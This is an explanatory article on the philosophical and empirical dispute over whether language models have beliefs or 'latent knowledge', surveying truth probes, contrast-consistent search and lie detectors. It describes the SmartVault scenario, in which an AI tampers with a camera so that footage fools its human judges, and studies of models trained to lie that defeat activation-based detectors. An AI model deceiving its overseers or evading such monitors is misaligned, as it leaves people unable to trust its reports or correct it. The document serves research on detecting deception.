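# Do language models have beliefs or knowledge? The philosophical dispute over "latent knowledge"

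## Latent knowledge, and the difference between information, belief and knowledge

In research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, "latent knowledge" means knowledge that a model has but does not express in its output. A chatbot may repeat a common misconception, or tell users what they want to hear, while the numbers it computes internally separate the true answer from the false one. Alignment researchers would like to read the true answer from those numbers. Philosophers have asked whether this internal information counts as knowledge, or even as belief, and how an observer could tell. Some hold that language models have beliefs in much the sense that people do, others that models have internal states that may fall short of belief, and others that it is a mistake to talk about models having beliefs at all.

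### Where the phrase comes from

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, introduces the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to human judges. Some sequences are far too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks fine. But it seems that to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have worked out somewhere that the swap or tampering would happen.

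Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, and they ask how to train a model to report it. The obvious method is to train a "reporter" on cases simple enough for people to judge. But in all those cases, an honest reporter, which translates the predictor's own picture of events, gives the same answers as one that merely works out what a human viewer would conclude, so the training data does not favour the honest one.

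Christiano and colleagues openly leave "knows" undefined. They expect no formal definition until someone solves the problem, and until then they leave the verdict to human judgment. They list signs that together strongly suggest knowledge. For example, the question concerns something concrete in the world, the model understands the words in it, and the model's computation contains a feature that correlates robustly with the fact, with this correlation helping to cause the model's good predictions. This is more than mere correlation, but it does not require the model to take anything to be true. Christiano and colleagues defend the looseness by arguing that existing proposals fail even in cases where nobody would dispute that the model knew. This seems a reasonable way to find flaws in training methods on paper, but it is a weaker basis for measurement, because a researcher testing a real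 model has no such agreed case to rely on.

A year later, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned the problem into one that researchers could work on with existing models. The task was to answer yes-no questions from a model's internal numbers alone, without using its outputs or telling the method which answers are right. Their technique, contrast-consistent search, looks for a pattern that behaves consistently across a statement and its negation. They describe their target as a model's "beliefs" or "knowledge", in quotation marks and as if the two were interchangeable, and elsewhere they write of what models know without quotation marks. They also concede that in practice the method "just finds a direction in representation space that attains high accuracy".

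### What a probe reads, and what a belief is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the text passes through a series of layers, and at each layer the network represents every token as a list of numbers, which it refines using the surrounding text. These numbers, called activations, change with the text, while the weights, the numbers that govern the computation, stay fixed after training.

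A probe is a small, separate classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To test whether a model registers that the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, a researcher collects sentences with known answers, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict "singular" or "plural" from them. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry that information. A truth probe works the same way but predicts "true" or "false". Millière and Buckner stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and that the model may not use it.

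A proposition is the true or false claim that a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude we have when we take something to be the case, and adds that we can believe something without thinking about it. People believe that they have heads, for example, but rarely think about it. Credence is degree of belief. Someone who thinks the chance of rain today is one in four has a credence of 0.25 that it will rain.

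The philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to identify such attitudes in AI systems. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes dispositional belief, which a person has even when it is inactive, from occurrent judgment, which is active at a particular moment. For example, Chalmers still believes that Paris is the capital of France when he is asleep, whereas he judges that France has won more medals than Australia when he is actively considering it. He suggests that a neural network's weights would encode dispositional beliefs and its activations would encode occurrent judgments.

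If that is right, it limits what a probe can find. A probe has access to activations, so at best it detects how the model judges a particular statement in a particular text. Burns and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They say their method works only if the model can evaluate the truth of the input and is actively doing so, and that it is unclear when both conditions hold. A probe's failure therefore does not show that the model lacks a stored belief.

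Chalmers also warns against confusing a proposition with an attitude towards it. A system might represent *an earthquake has occurred* because it believes this, because its goal is an earthquake, or because it is merely supposing that one has occurred, and these cases have very different implications for safety. He does not insist that the system have a mind. A thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, and Chalmers calls such states "generalized propositional attitudes" without settling whether a thermostat or a language model believes anything in the ordinary sense.

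### Three readings of "the model knows the statement is false"

Suppose a model tells a user that a statement is true, but a probe on its activations outputs "false", and a researcher concludes that the model knows the statement is false. The researcher might mean that the activations carry that information, that the model believes the statement is false, or that the model knows it in the full sense.

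The information claim needs the least evidence. It holds if a probe can accurately predict truth and falsity on statements outside its training data. Information in this sense is everywhere. *scattered thoughts on what it means for an llm to believe*, a forum post recording a conversation with the AI safety researchers Max Heitmann and Miles Kodama, gives the example of the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The tower itself carries that information but believes nothing. All three agreed that an AI agent believes the proposition if it books travel to Paris when someone requests a trip to the tower. They disagreed about a plain language model. Heitmann denied that it has beliefs because it cannot act on the information, while the post's author thought that completing the sentence correctly was enough for some kind of belief.

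The belief claim is true only if the model itself takes the statement to be false. The evidence needed to show this depends on what belief is, and an accurate probe doesn't provide it on either of the following views. On the representationalist view, a researcher would need to find that the internal state steers the model's behaviour, so that altering the state alters the output. On the interpretationist view, the researcher would need to find that crediting the model with the belief explains what it does across many situations.

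The knowledge claim adds that the statement is false and that the model's belief meets some further condition, such as resting on good grounds. Part of the evidence for this lies outside the activations, because someone has to check whether the statement is false and probably also how the model formed its belief.

How much the distinction between information and belief matters depends on what the alignment claim is for. If a probe reliably separated tampering from normal operation, including in cases that people cannot check, the owner of the SmartVault would not need to know whether the predictor believed anything. Accusing a model of lying does require a claim about belief, because to lie is to assert what one takes to be false. A model is not lying merely because its activations correlate with falsehood. Wrongly concluding that a model is honest is probably more dangerous than wrongly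 accusing it of lying. When a monitor detects no conflict between probe and output, this shows that the model is honest only if the probe tracks what the model takes to be true.

Knowing what a model believes may also be more useful than knowing what information it contains. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), suggest that measuring a model's beliefs might help researchers predict what it will do and, if the measurements are good enough, intervene on it. They add that the model's representation of truth must help guide its outputs, so showing only that the information is present does not justify those predictions.

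Calling a model's belief knowledge assumes that the belief is true. Christiano and colleagues care most about cases where people cannot find out for themselves whether the diamond is gone. In those cases, saying that the model knows it is gone assumes what the owner wanted to find out. Evaluators could hope to establish only that the model believes the diamond is gone and that it has been right where they were able to check, but a very capable model can still be confidently wrong.

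Researchers easily slip between "information", "belief" and "knowledge". On its page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the open research group EleutherAI moves in a single sentence from the "beliefs" of models to what systems "know" to recovering "that information". The abstract of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* begins with patterns in activations that track the true state of the world and ends with probes that report a model's "knowledge". In the experiment, models were fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and probes could usually still recover the right answer. This is good evidence that the activations contain the information. Calling it "knowledge" does little harm here because the researchers already had the right answers, but it would do more harm where nobody had them.

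### Five definitions of knowledge and one platypus

Even someone who grants that a model has a true belief may hesitate to call it knowledge. Researchers in language processing have often said that a model knows a fact if it can complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". But the same model may answer "Hamburg" when the prompt is reworded. To set a stricter standard, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turned five definitions of knowledge from epistemology into conditions on a language model. They then tried some of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the proposition that platypuses are mammals. They treated "belief" as high confidence in a proposition relative to its alternatives, a working assumption that many philosophers would not accept.

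| Definition | What it takes for a model to know a proposition | Does Llama-3 know that platypuses are mammals? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief, closed under implication | The proposition is true; the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that implies its negation | No |
| Justified true belief | The proposition is true; the model believes it; a justification is available | Yes |
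| Knowledge as primitive | The proposition is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Trivially yes, if stating it is enough |
| Intellectual virtue | The proposition is true; the model believes it, and only the aim of truth causes the belief | No test |
| Predictive usefulness | The model probably has true beliefs about the proposition and the relevant things that follow from it | Yes |

The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model has a belief that contradicts the one under test. On the first definition, it therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals.

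This verdict looks too harsh. People accept "Mammals do not lay eggs" as a generalisation with exceptions, just as they accept that birds fly, and most teachers would not conclude that a biology student who gave the same four answers didn't know what a platypus is. No human meets the closure condition either, since it would require anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem. Fierro and colleagues take the definition from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, but the passage they quote from him says only that a belief cannot exist without any related beliefs, which is a much milder requirement.

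The definition by predictive usefulness, drawn from J. L. Austin, requires consistency only for the most part and only among relevant propositions. The belief that mammals do not lay eggs gives the right answer for nearly all mammals, so the model meets this requirement.

The model also meets the standard of justified true belief. When Fierro and colleagues asked for a step-by-step explanation, it defined mammals, listed the platypus's mammalian features, and noted that the animal is a mammal despite lacking some of the usual ones. They judged the steps correct and counted them as a justification. But an explanation that a model produces on request need not be what led it to its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content of a model's written reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its final answer is correct.

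In 1963 Edmund Gettier raised a problem for defining knowledge as justified true belief. In one example of the problem, a man mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep there. His belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, because there is a real sheep in the field that he can't see. Linda Zagzebski's virtue definition responds to such cases by requiring that the believer reach the truth *because* of aiming at it. There is no settled test for this in a language model, though Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing an answer to training data and showing that the model distinguishes reliable sources from unreliable ones. The definition also fits poorly with the reason for studying latent knowledge, since Burns and colleagues worry that training rewards imitation or human approval rather than truth. A model might still come to track truth because doing so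 helps it predict text, but truthfulness would then hardly be its only motive.

The primitive account, which Fierro and colleagues attribute to Timothy Williamson, is the least useful. If the "knowledge bank" is whatever the model outputs, then the model counts as knowing even the false things it outputs. Williamson would reject this, because he holds that nobody can know a falsehood. The bank could instead be a distinct component inside the model, but Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had found one. They recommend using other definitions.

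### Opinion in 2024 and since

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. When asked whether large language models currently have knowledge in practice, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes, a difference of about one person. Larger shares of both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, said that such models can know things in theory.

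The answers about definitions are perhaps more informative. The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers, with 62% agreeing, and 57% of computer scientists also agreed with it, but Fierro and colleagues did not know how to test it. Philosophers mostly rejected predictive usefulness (60% disagreed) and leaned against true belief (49%), although these two definitions are the closest to how researchers test models.

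These figures record what volunteers, recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, thought in 2024 about models that are now old. The survey question on true belief also left out the closure condition, which may have made that definition look weaker than it is. The disagreement continues, and Millière and Buckner's 2026 review describes positions that range from outright denial that models have beliefs to full acceptance. Some of the vocabulary has become more guarded. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026), by Mendozza and Fierro's co-author Anders Søgaard, uses probes to look for "belief-like representations", although its title refers simply to "beliefs".

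## What truth probes detect, and why it may not be belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two well-known kinds of truth probe, assuming for the tests that language models have some beliefs. The probes failed on very simple new sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann gave reasons to think that better probes might also fail to find beliefs. They argued separately that sceptics had not ruled out beliefs in language models.

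### Probes that failed on the word "not"

One kind of probe learns from labelled examples. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected about 6,000 true and false statements on six topics, such as animals, cities and inventions. They trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, because success on an unseen topic would suggest that the probe had found something general. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and added 10,000 statements about capital cities. They then negated some test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers of the model.

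| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy on scientific facts | Accuracy on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without negation | Other topics, without negation | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | Other topics, without negation | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated | All topics without negation, plus negations from the other column's topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe with no information about the negated sentences would score about 50%. A score of 37% means the probe often gave a sentence and its negation the same label. It may have learned something like whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "earth", "orbits" and "sun" do with or without a "not". The extra training helped only a little, even though it included the unnegated version of every test sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training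 data but not elsewhere.

### Contrast-consistent search

The other kind of probe comes from contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method of Burns and colleagues. It uses pairs made of a statement, x⁺, and its negation, x⁻. The probe p gives each of them a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, across the pairs:

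loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two numbers sum to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could meet that condition by outputting 0.5 for every statement, which the second term prevents.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in some statement. A probe that matched this credence would output 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation, for a loss of 0 + 0.4² = 0.16. A probe that output 0.99 and 0.01 would be equally consistent, but its loss would be only 0.01² = 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values whatever the model's credence. Levinstein and Herrmann infer that CCS could at best identify which statements a model believes, not how strongly it believes them. A loss that favoured an output of 0.6 would have to depend on which statements are true, and CCS was designed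 to work without that information.

On pairs made from the scientific facts and the company statements, their CCS probes reached very low loss but were only 50–57% accurate. CCS does not determine which end of its scale means "true", so researchers reverse the labels of any probe that is right less than half the time, which makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy. Some probes had learned to detect negation. One probe at the last layer had an average output of 0.97 for unnegated sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half of each group were true.

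Burns and colleagues tried to stop probes from separating negated from unnegated sentences by normalising the activations (subtracting each group's average and dividing by its spread). The journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* clarifies that only the non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, could still separate them. The linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, could not, but they still found low-loss directions unrelated to truth.

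These results do not show that CCS always fails, since Burns and colleagues had often reported accuracy above 80%. But accuracy was only 62% for GPT-J, the one model they tested that has the same basic design as LLaMA.

### Would a better probe find belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann accepted that someone might fix these failures, so they also gave three arguments that do not depend on them.

To train a supervised probe, researchers need statements that the model could know and that they can label with confidence. This excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the effects of a higher minimum wage. The remaining statements are mostly easy to look up and widely accepted, so a probe that detects whether a statement is both true and commonly believed would do as well on them as a probe that detects only whether it is true.

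Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives, for example by including facts that contradict a popular misconception, which are true but not commonly believed. They cannot rule out "true and checkable by whoever labelled the data", because a statement outside that category never gets a reliable label. This alternative matters most for alignment, because the owner of the SmartVault wants a probe for the cases that nobody can check.

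Another argument is that a probe may extract information that the model does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing whatever the uncle predicts. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them and keeps buying stocks based on his own bad predictions. A probe is in the investor's position, because training rewards the probe for accuracy and doesn't change the model. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt a condition from Jacqueline Harding, that the model must use a representation to accomplish its task. The example shows that a probe's accuracy is the wrong evidence for beliefs, but it doesn't show that models lack them.

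The remaining argument is aimed at CCS, which can train on contested statements because it needs no labels. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that coherence cannot single out truth either. For any property P of a statement x, such as being commonly believed,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would seem to pass the consistency test too.

The identity is correct, but its second term is the probability that x is not both true and commonly believed. CCS instead applies the same probe to x and to its negation, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would have to judge whether the *negation* is true and commonly believed. For example, "Goldfish forget everything within seconds" is false but popular. The probe should output 0 for this sentence because it is false, and 0 for its negation because few people believe it. The loss is then 1, which is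 worse than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 to both. In general, the two outputs sum to the probability that the true sentence of the pair is commonly believed, which can be less than 1.

The conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. "Believed by most people" is true of exactly one sentence in the goldfish pair, so a probe for that property has zero loss while giving the wrong answer. The same goes for a probe for agreement with a particular religion or political party, wherever that religion or party has a definite view. If the training pairs contain no popular misconceptions, a probe for "true and commonly believed" also has zero loss.

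### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for every way of sorting the questions into two groups, however arbitrary, there is a probe that sorts them that way with the lowest possible loss. The questions could be sorted by any yes-or-no feature, such as whether they contain an even number of letters. If h is 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the rest, a probe that outputs h for the first text in each pair and 1 − h for the second has a loss of zero, because the outputs sum to 1 and the smaller one is 0.

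A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be changed to give any classification by subtracting both outputs from 1 wherever it gives the unwanted answer, and this leaves a slightly corrected version of the loss unchanged. Neither theorem requires the probe to apply one natural property to both texts, so the objection to Levinstein and Herrmann's identity does not affect either.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that their theorems prove such probes exist, but not that training would find one or that a simple probe could compute the arbitrary feature. Their experiments suggest that the problem is real. In one, they used film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two other unsupervised methods did well on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end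 of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and a substantial number of the CCS probes perfectly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

No real dataset has such an odd feature, so the next experiment inserted the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. In a subtler version, the prompt left out Alice's opinion of the final example but showed her answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer when the topic was a company, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right one.

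A supervised probe worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained information about the right answer. The unsupervised methods had detected the most prominent feature, but it is less clear that this feature represented Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the film-review test might only have detected whether "positive" or "negative" in the sentence about Alice matched the last word of the prompt.

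Burns suggested that a model probably has few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from tracking what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, adding consistency conditions to CCS will not identify the model's own knowledge.

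### Truth directions that survive negation

The failure on negated sentences has proved easier to fix. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 model on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers, and on the opposites of those statements. They took activations from the middle layers, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann had used the last layer and two close to it. In the two larger models, true and false statements separated along clear directions, and probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

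Marks and Tegmark also checked that the probes were not just detecting likely text. Among negated statements, the likelier ones tend to be false. For example, the largest model rated France as the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true negated statements from false ones.

Their interventions are relevant to the example of the uncle. They gave the model a few statements about Spanish words labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by one without a label. Separately, they took a set of statements about cities, along with their negations, and subtracted the model's average activations for the false ones from its average for the true ones. When the unlabeled Spanish statement was false, they added this difference to the model's activations while it processed the statement. On their scale, 0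 means that this had no effect, and 1 means that the model called the false statement true as confidently as it does true statements. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85. When they instead subtracted the difference while the model processed true statements, the score for turning true into false was 0.97.

So the model does use something along this direction, at least when it labels statements as true or false, which partly answers the argument about use. But probes with similar accuracy can differ in how much their directions affect the model's verdicts. Directions from logistic regression, a standard way to train probes, classified the Spanish statements about as accurately but scored only 0.33 and 0.52 in the same intervention. The direction for likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 despite being a poor guide to truth, so changing a model's verdict doesn't prove that a direction represents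 truth.

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain why negation caused problems for truth probes. They report that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional space. One direction tracks truth in general, and along the other, the positions of true and false statements reverse when the statements contain a negation.

| Statement | Position on general direction | Position on negation-sensitive direction |
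|---|---|---|
| True, without negation | + | + |
| False, without negation | − | − |
| True, negated | + | − |
| False, negated | − | + |

Both directions separate true from false unnegated statements, so a probe trained only on those will usually rely on a mixture of the two. On negated statements, the two directions produce opposite classifications. If the negation-sensitive direction has more weight in the mixture, the probe scores below 50%, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did. This may also explain why adding negated statements to the training data helped so little. For the test on scientific facts, they added only 550 to about 16,000 unnegated ones, so the probe could misclassify them with little effect on its overall training error.

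Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier to find a general truth direction using both affirmative and negated statements. It was about 94% accurate on simple facts and did about as well at detecting lies that a model told in realistic scenarios. This answers the claim that probes cannot handle negation. The argument about labels still applies, because these probes were also trained on simple statements whose truth people already knew. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger likewise conceded that the general direction might be a combination of other features, and that only tests on many more kinds of text could settle the question.

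*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that different types of truth have overlapping but distinct directions, and that probes trained on factual truth fail to detect sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). A probe trained on all the types together still found a general direction.

### Lie detectors in 2026

By 2025 some probes looked close to the lie detector that Levinstein and Herrmann said did not exist. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary chat, though they thought this was not yet good enough for a robust defence. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73% of deceptive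 responses.

Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute then tested four detectors. Two were activation probes, one used the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions, and one was another AI model that read the first model's written reasoning. Across 31 open-weight models instructed to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. This is evidence against the idea that probes work only on small, simple systems.

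The results were much worse for 13 models that the researchers had *trained* to lie. The accuracy of the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's fell from 85% to 52%, and that of the unrelated questions fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance. The accuracy of a new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 81% to 65%. The model that read the written reasoning did best, at 82%. (These are medians that weight lies and honest answers equally.) The activations were still of some use, because both probes tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers, even where the threshold for calling something a lie no longer worked.

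Cooney and colleagues also had to show that their 13 models believed the opposite of what they said. They kept only answers where the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning. One model, for example, reasoned that the user was female but denied having any information about the user's gender. The researchers then gave some of the models new tasks in which the belief would matter, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on the newer of two Qwen systems acted on the belief about gender in 78% of these cases, and those based on the older one did so in 60%.

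This is better evidence of belief than most earlier tests had, but the models had learned from examples of written reasoning, so their reasoning might not reflect what drives their answers. Only six of the 13 models did the new tasks. Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge a circularity, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Their selection favoured lies that show up in written reasoning, which partly explains why the detector that reads the reasoning performed best. They conclude that no current detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, though weaker signals could still help in an audit.

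von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked at role-play. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from the same model playing someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's "default belief", which they define as what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. Whether the character has beliefs of its own is a separate matter.

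Most of the eight earlier probes the researchers tested seemed to do well on Llama 3.3 70B, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94, where 1 means the probe ranks every honest answer above every false one and 0.5 is chance. But a probe could score 1 just by detecting which instructions the model had received. When the researchers put honest and false answers after the same role-play instructions, the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, while a version of the probes of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues fell only from 0.90 to 0.89.

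That version failed a different test. The researchers asked the model simple questions, told it how to format its answers, and compared a true answer in the wrong format with a false one in the right format. The probe scored 0.11, so it nearly always preferred the false answer. In the probe's training data, the model had been asked to state a fact, so true statements also followed the instruction. Levinstein and Herrmann had predicted this kind of confusion, but they described a probe that mistakes common belief for truth, whereas this one mistook following instructions for truth.

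von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that also included questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. It scored about 0.98 on the role-played answers, with or without shared instructions, and passed the format test perfectly. They expect that other confusions remain. On another model, the "did you lie?" probe passed their three tests for known confusions almost perfectly and still scored only 0.17 on role-play under shared instructions. Their own probe's success also leaves open what it detects. They discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong, so on the remaining questions the truth and the assistant's belief always agree, and a probe for either one would get the same score.

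## Belief as an internal representation that the model uses

A probe can find a model's beliefs only if the model has some, and some researchers argue that language models are not the kind of thing that can have beliefs. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches words together according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They denied that the text it produces rests on any model of the world.

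### The argument from next-token prediction

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) makes a similar case about the "bare-bones" model, meaning the trained network without the chatbot software around it. Shanahan thinks that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing, even though they seem to be asking about history. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "little star" is a good continuation of "Twinkle twinkle". The model's task is the same in both cases, although users care that one completion states a fact and the other belongs to a nursery rhyme.

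Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does. Saying that Wikipedia "knows" Burundi is south of Rwanda is a figure of speech. He denies that any internal mechanisms the bare model acquires in training deserve to be called beliefs, because they "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the text. The model cannot check its words against reality, and he thinks a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them on evidence from the world.

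Two years later, Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, wrote that many readers had misunderstood him. His point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, not that a model is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. He still finds the word misleading for a bare model, and not fully appropriate for a simple chatbot, which cannot look to see whether a pot is full of water. But he thinks less caution is needed as a system gains access to images or the web, the ability to run code, or a body. He is clarifying his earlier view rather than reversing it, and he neither repeats nor withdraws the claim that a bare model's mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. By his own standard, though, talk of belief is easier to justify for an agent that searches the web and tests its own code than for the chatbots of 2022.

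### The investor's beliefs

Levinstein and Herrmann think the argument from prediction confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still has beliefs about companies, which help her make money. Decision theory represents such an agent's beliefs with a probability function and her desires with a utility function. She cares only about utility, but she needs beliefs to obtain it. In the same way, a model might track what is true because this helps it predict text. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and they too ended up tracking the truth about many things.

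This reply shows that being trained only to predict doesn't rule out having beliefs. It does not show that any model has beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that it does. They cite theoretical work on situations where accurate beliefs bring no advantage, including some strategic interactions where misperceiving the stakes is an advantage. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter".

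The reply also barely addresses Shanahan's point about access to reality, because the investor can check her beliefs against company accounts and share prices. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that a sceptic could accept that a model tracks something like truth and still deny that its internal states are about the world. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes roughly this position, arguing that because models are trained from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens.

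That argument again infers what is inside the model from its training goal, so it needs support from what researchers find there. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, 2026) reviews the evidence. Its main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. Probes could read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

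This is strong evidence that the model represents the board and uses the representation. It is weaker evidence that models represent the world in general because, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the rules of Othello work much like a grammar that permits some sequences of moves and forbids others. They also cite a study in which Llama-2's activations encoded the locations of places and the dates of events.

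But matching structure cannot settle what a state refers to, because different things can share the same structure. A model's map of how city names occur together in text might closely resemble a map of the cities. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that causal links to the world can be indirect. A barometer reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, since falling air pressure causes both. Cats affect a model indirectly, through the text people write about them. Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representations partly drive what models do, but stays neutral on whether they represent the world or only features of text.

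### Four standards for a belief

If the question is empirical, researchers need to know what would count as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human belief work badly on it. Economists can pay a forecaster who announces probability x 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects to earn $0.79 by announcing 0.7 but only $0.70 by announcing certainty, so they have a reason to be honest. A language model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care. But researchers can inspect and alter every number inside a model, which they cannot do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a mechanism by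 which the model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag to work out what to write. They do not claim that all belief requires such a mechanism.

**Accuracy.** A probe's readings of the representation should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly argued that we can't interpret a stranger's language without assuming that the stranger is right about most obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, which would allow for a model that its developers had trained on falsehoods. They decided against this because reasonableness is much harder to test.

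Researchers have to test accuracy on settled facts, so accuracy alone, like supervised probes, cannot distinguish truth from common belief.

The representation should be coherent, which means that it should roughly obey logic and the laws of probability, for combinations of sentences as well as simple ones. If a model has a credence of 0.9 that Paris is in France and 0.8 that Proust was French, its credence that both are true should be between 0.7 and 0.8. Sentences that mean the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same value. Without coherence, readings could conflict, and it would be unclear which one was the model's belief.

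Researchers can test whether a model's credences are coherent without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences for "even" and "odd" should sum to 1. Coherence alone is too weak to show that a representation is a belief, as the failures of CCS showed.

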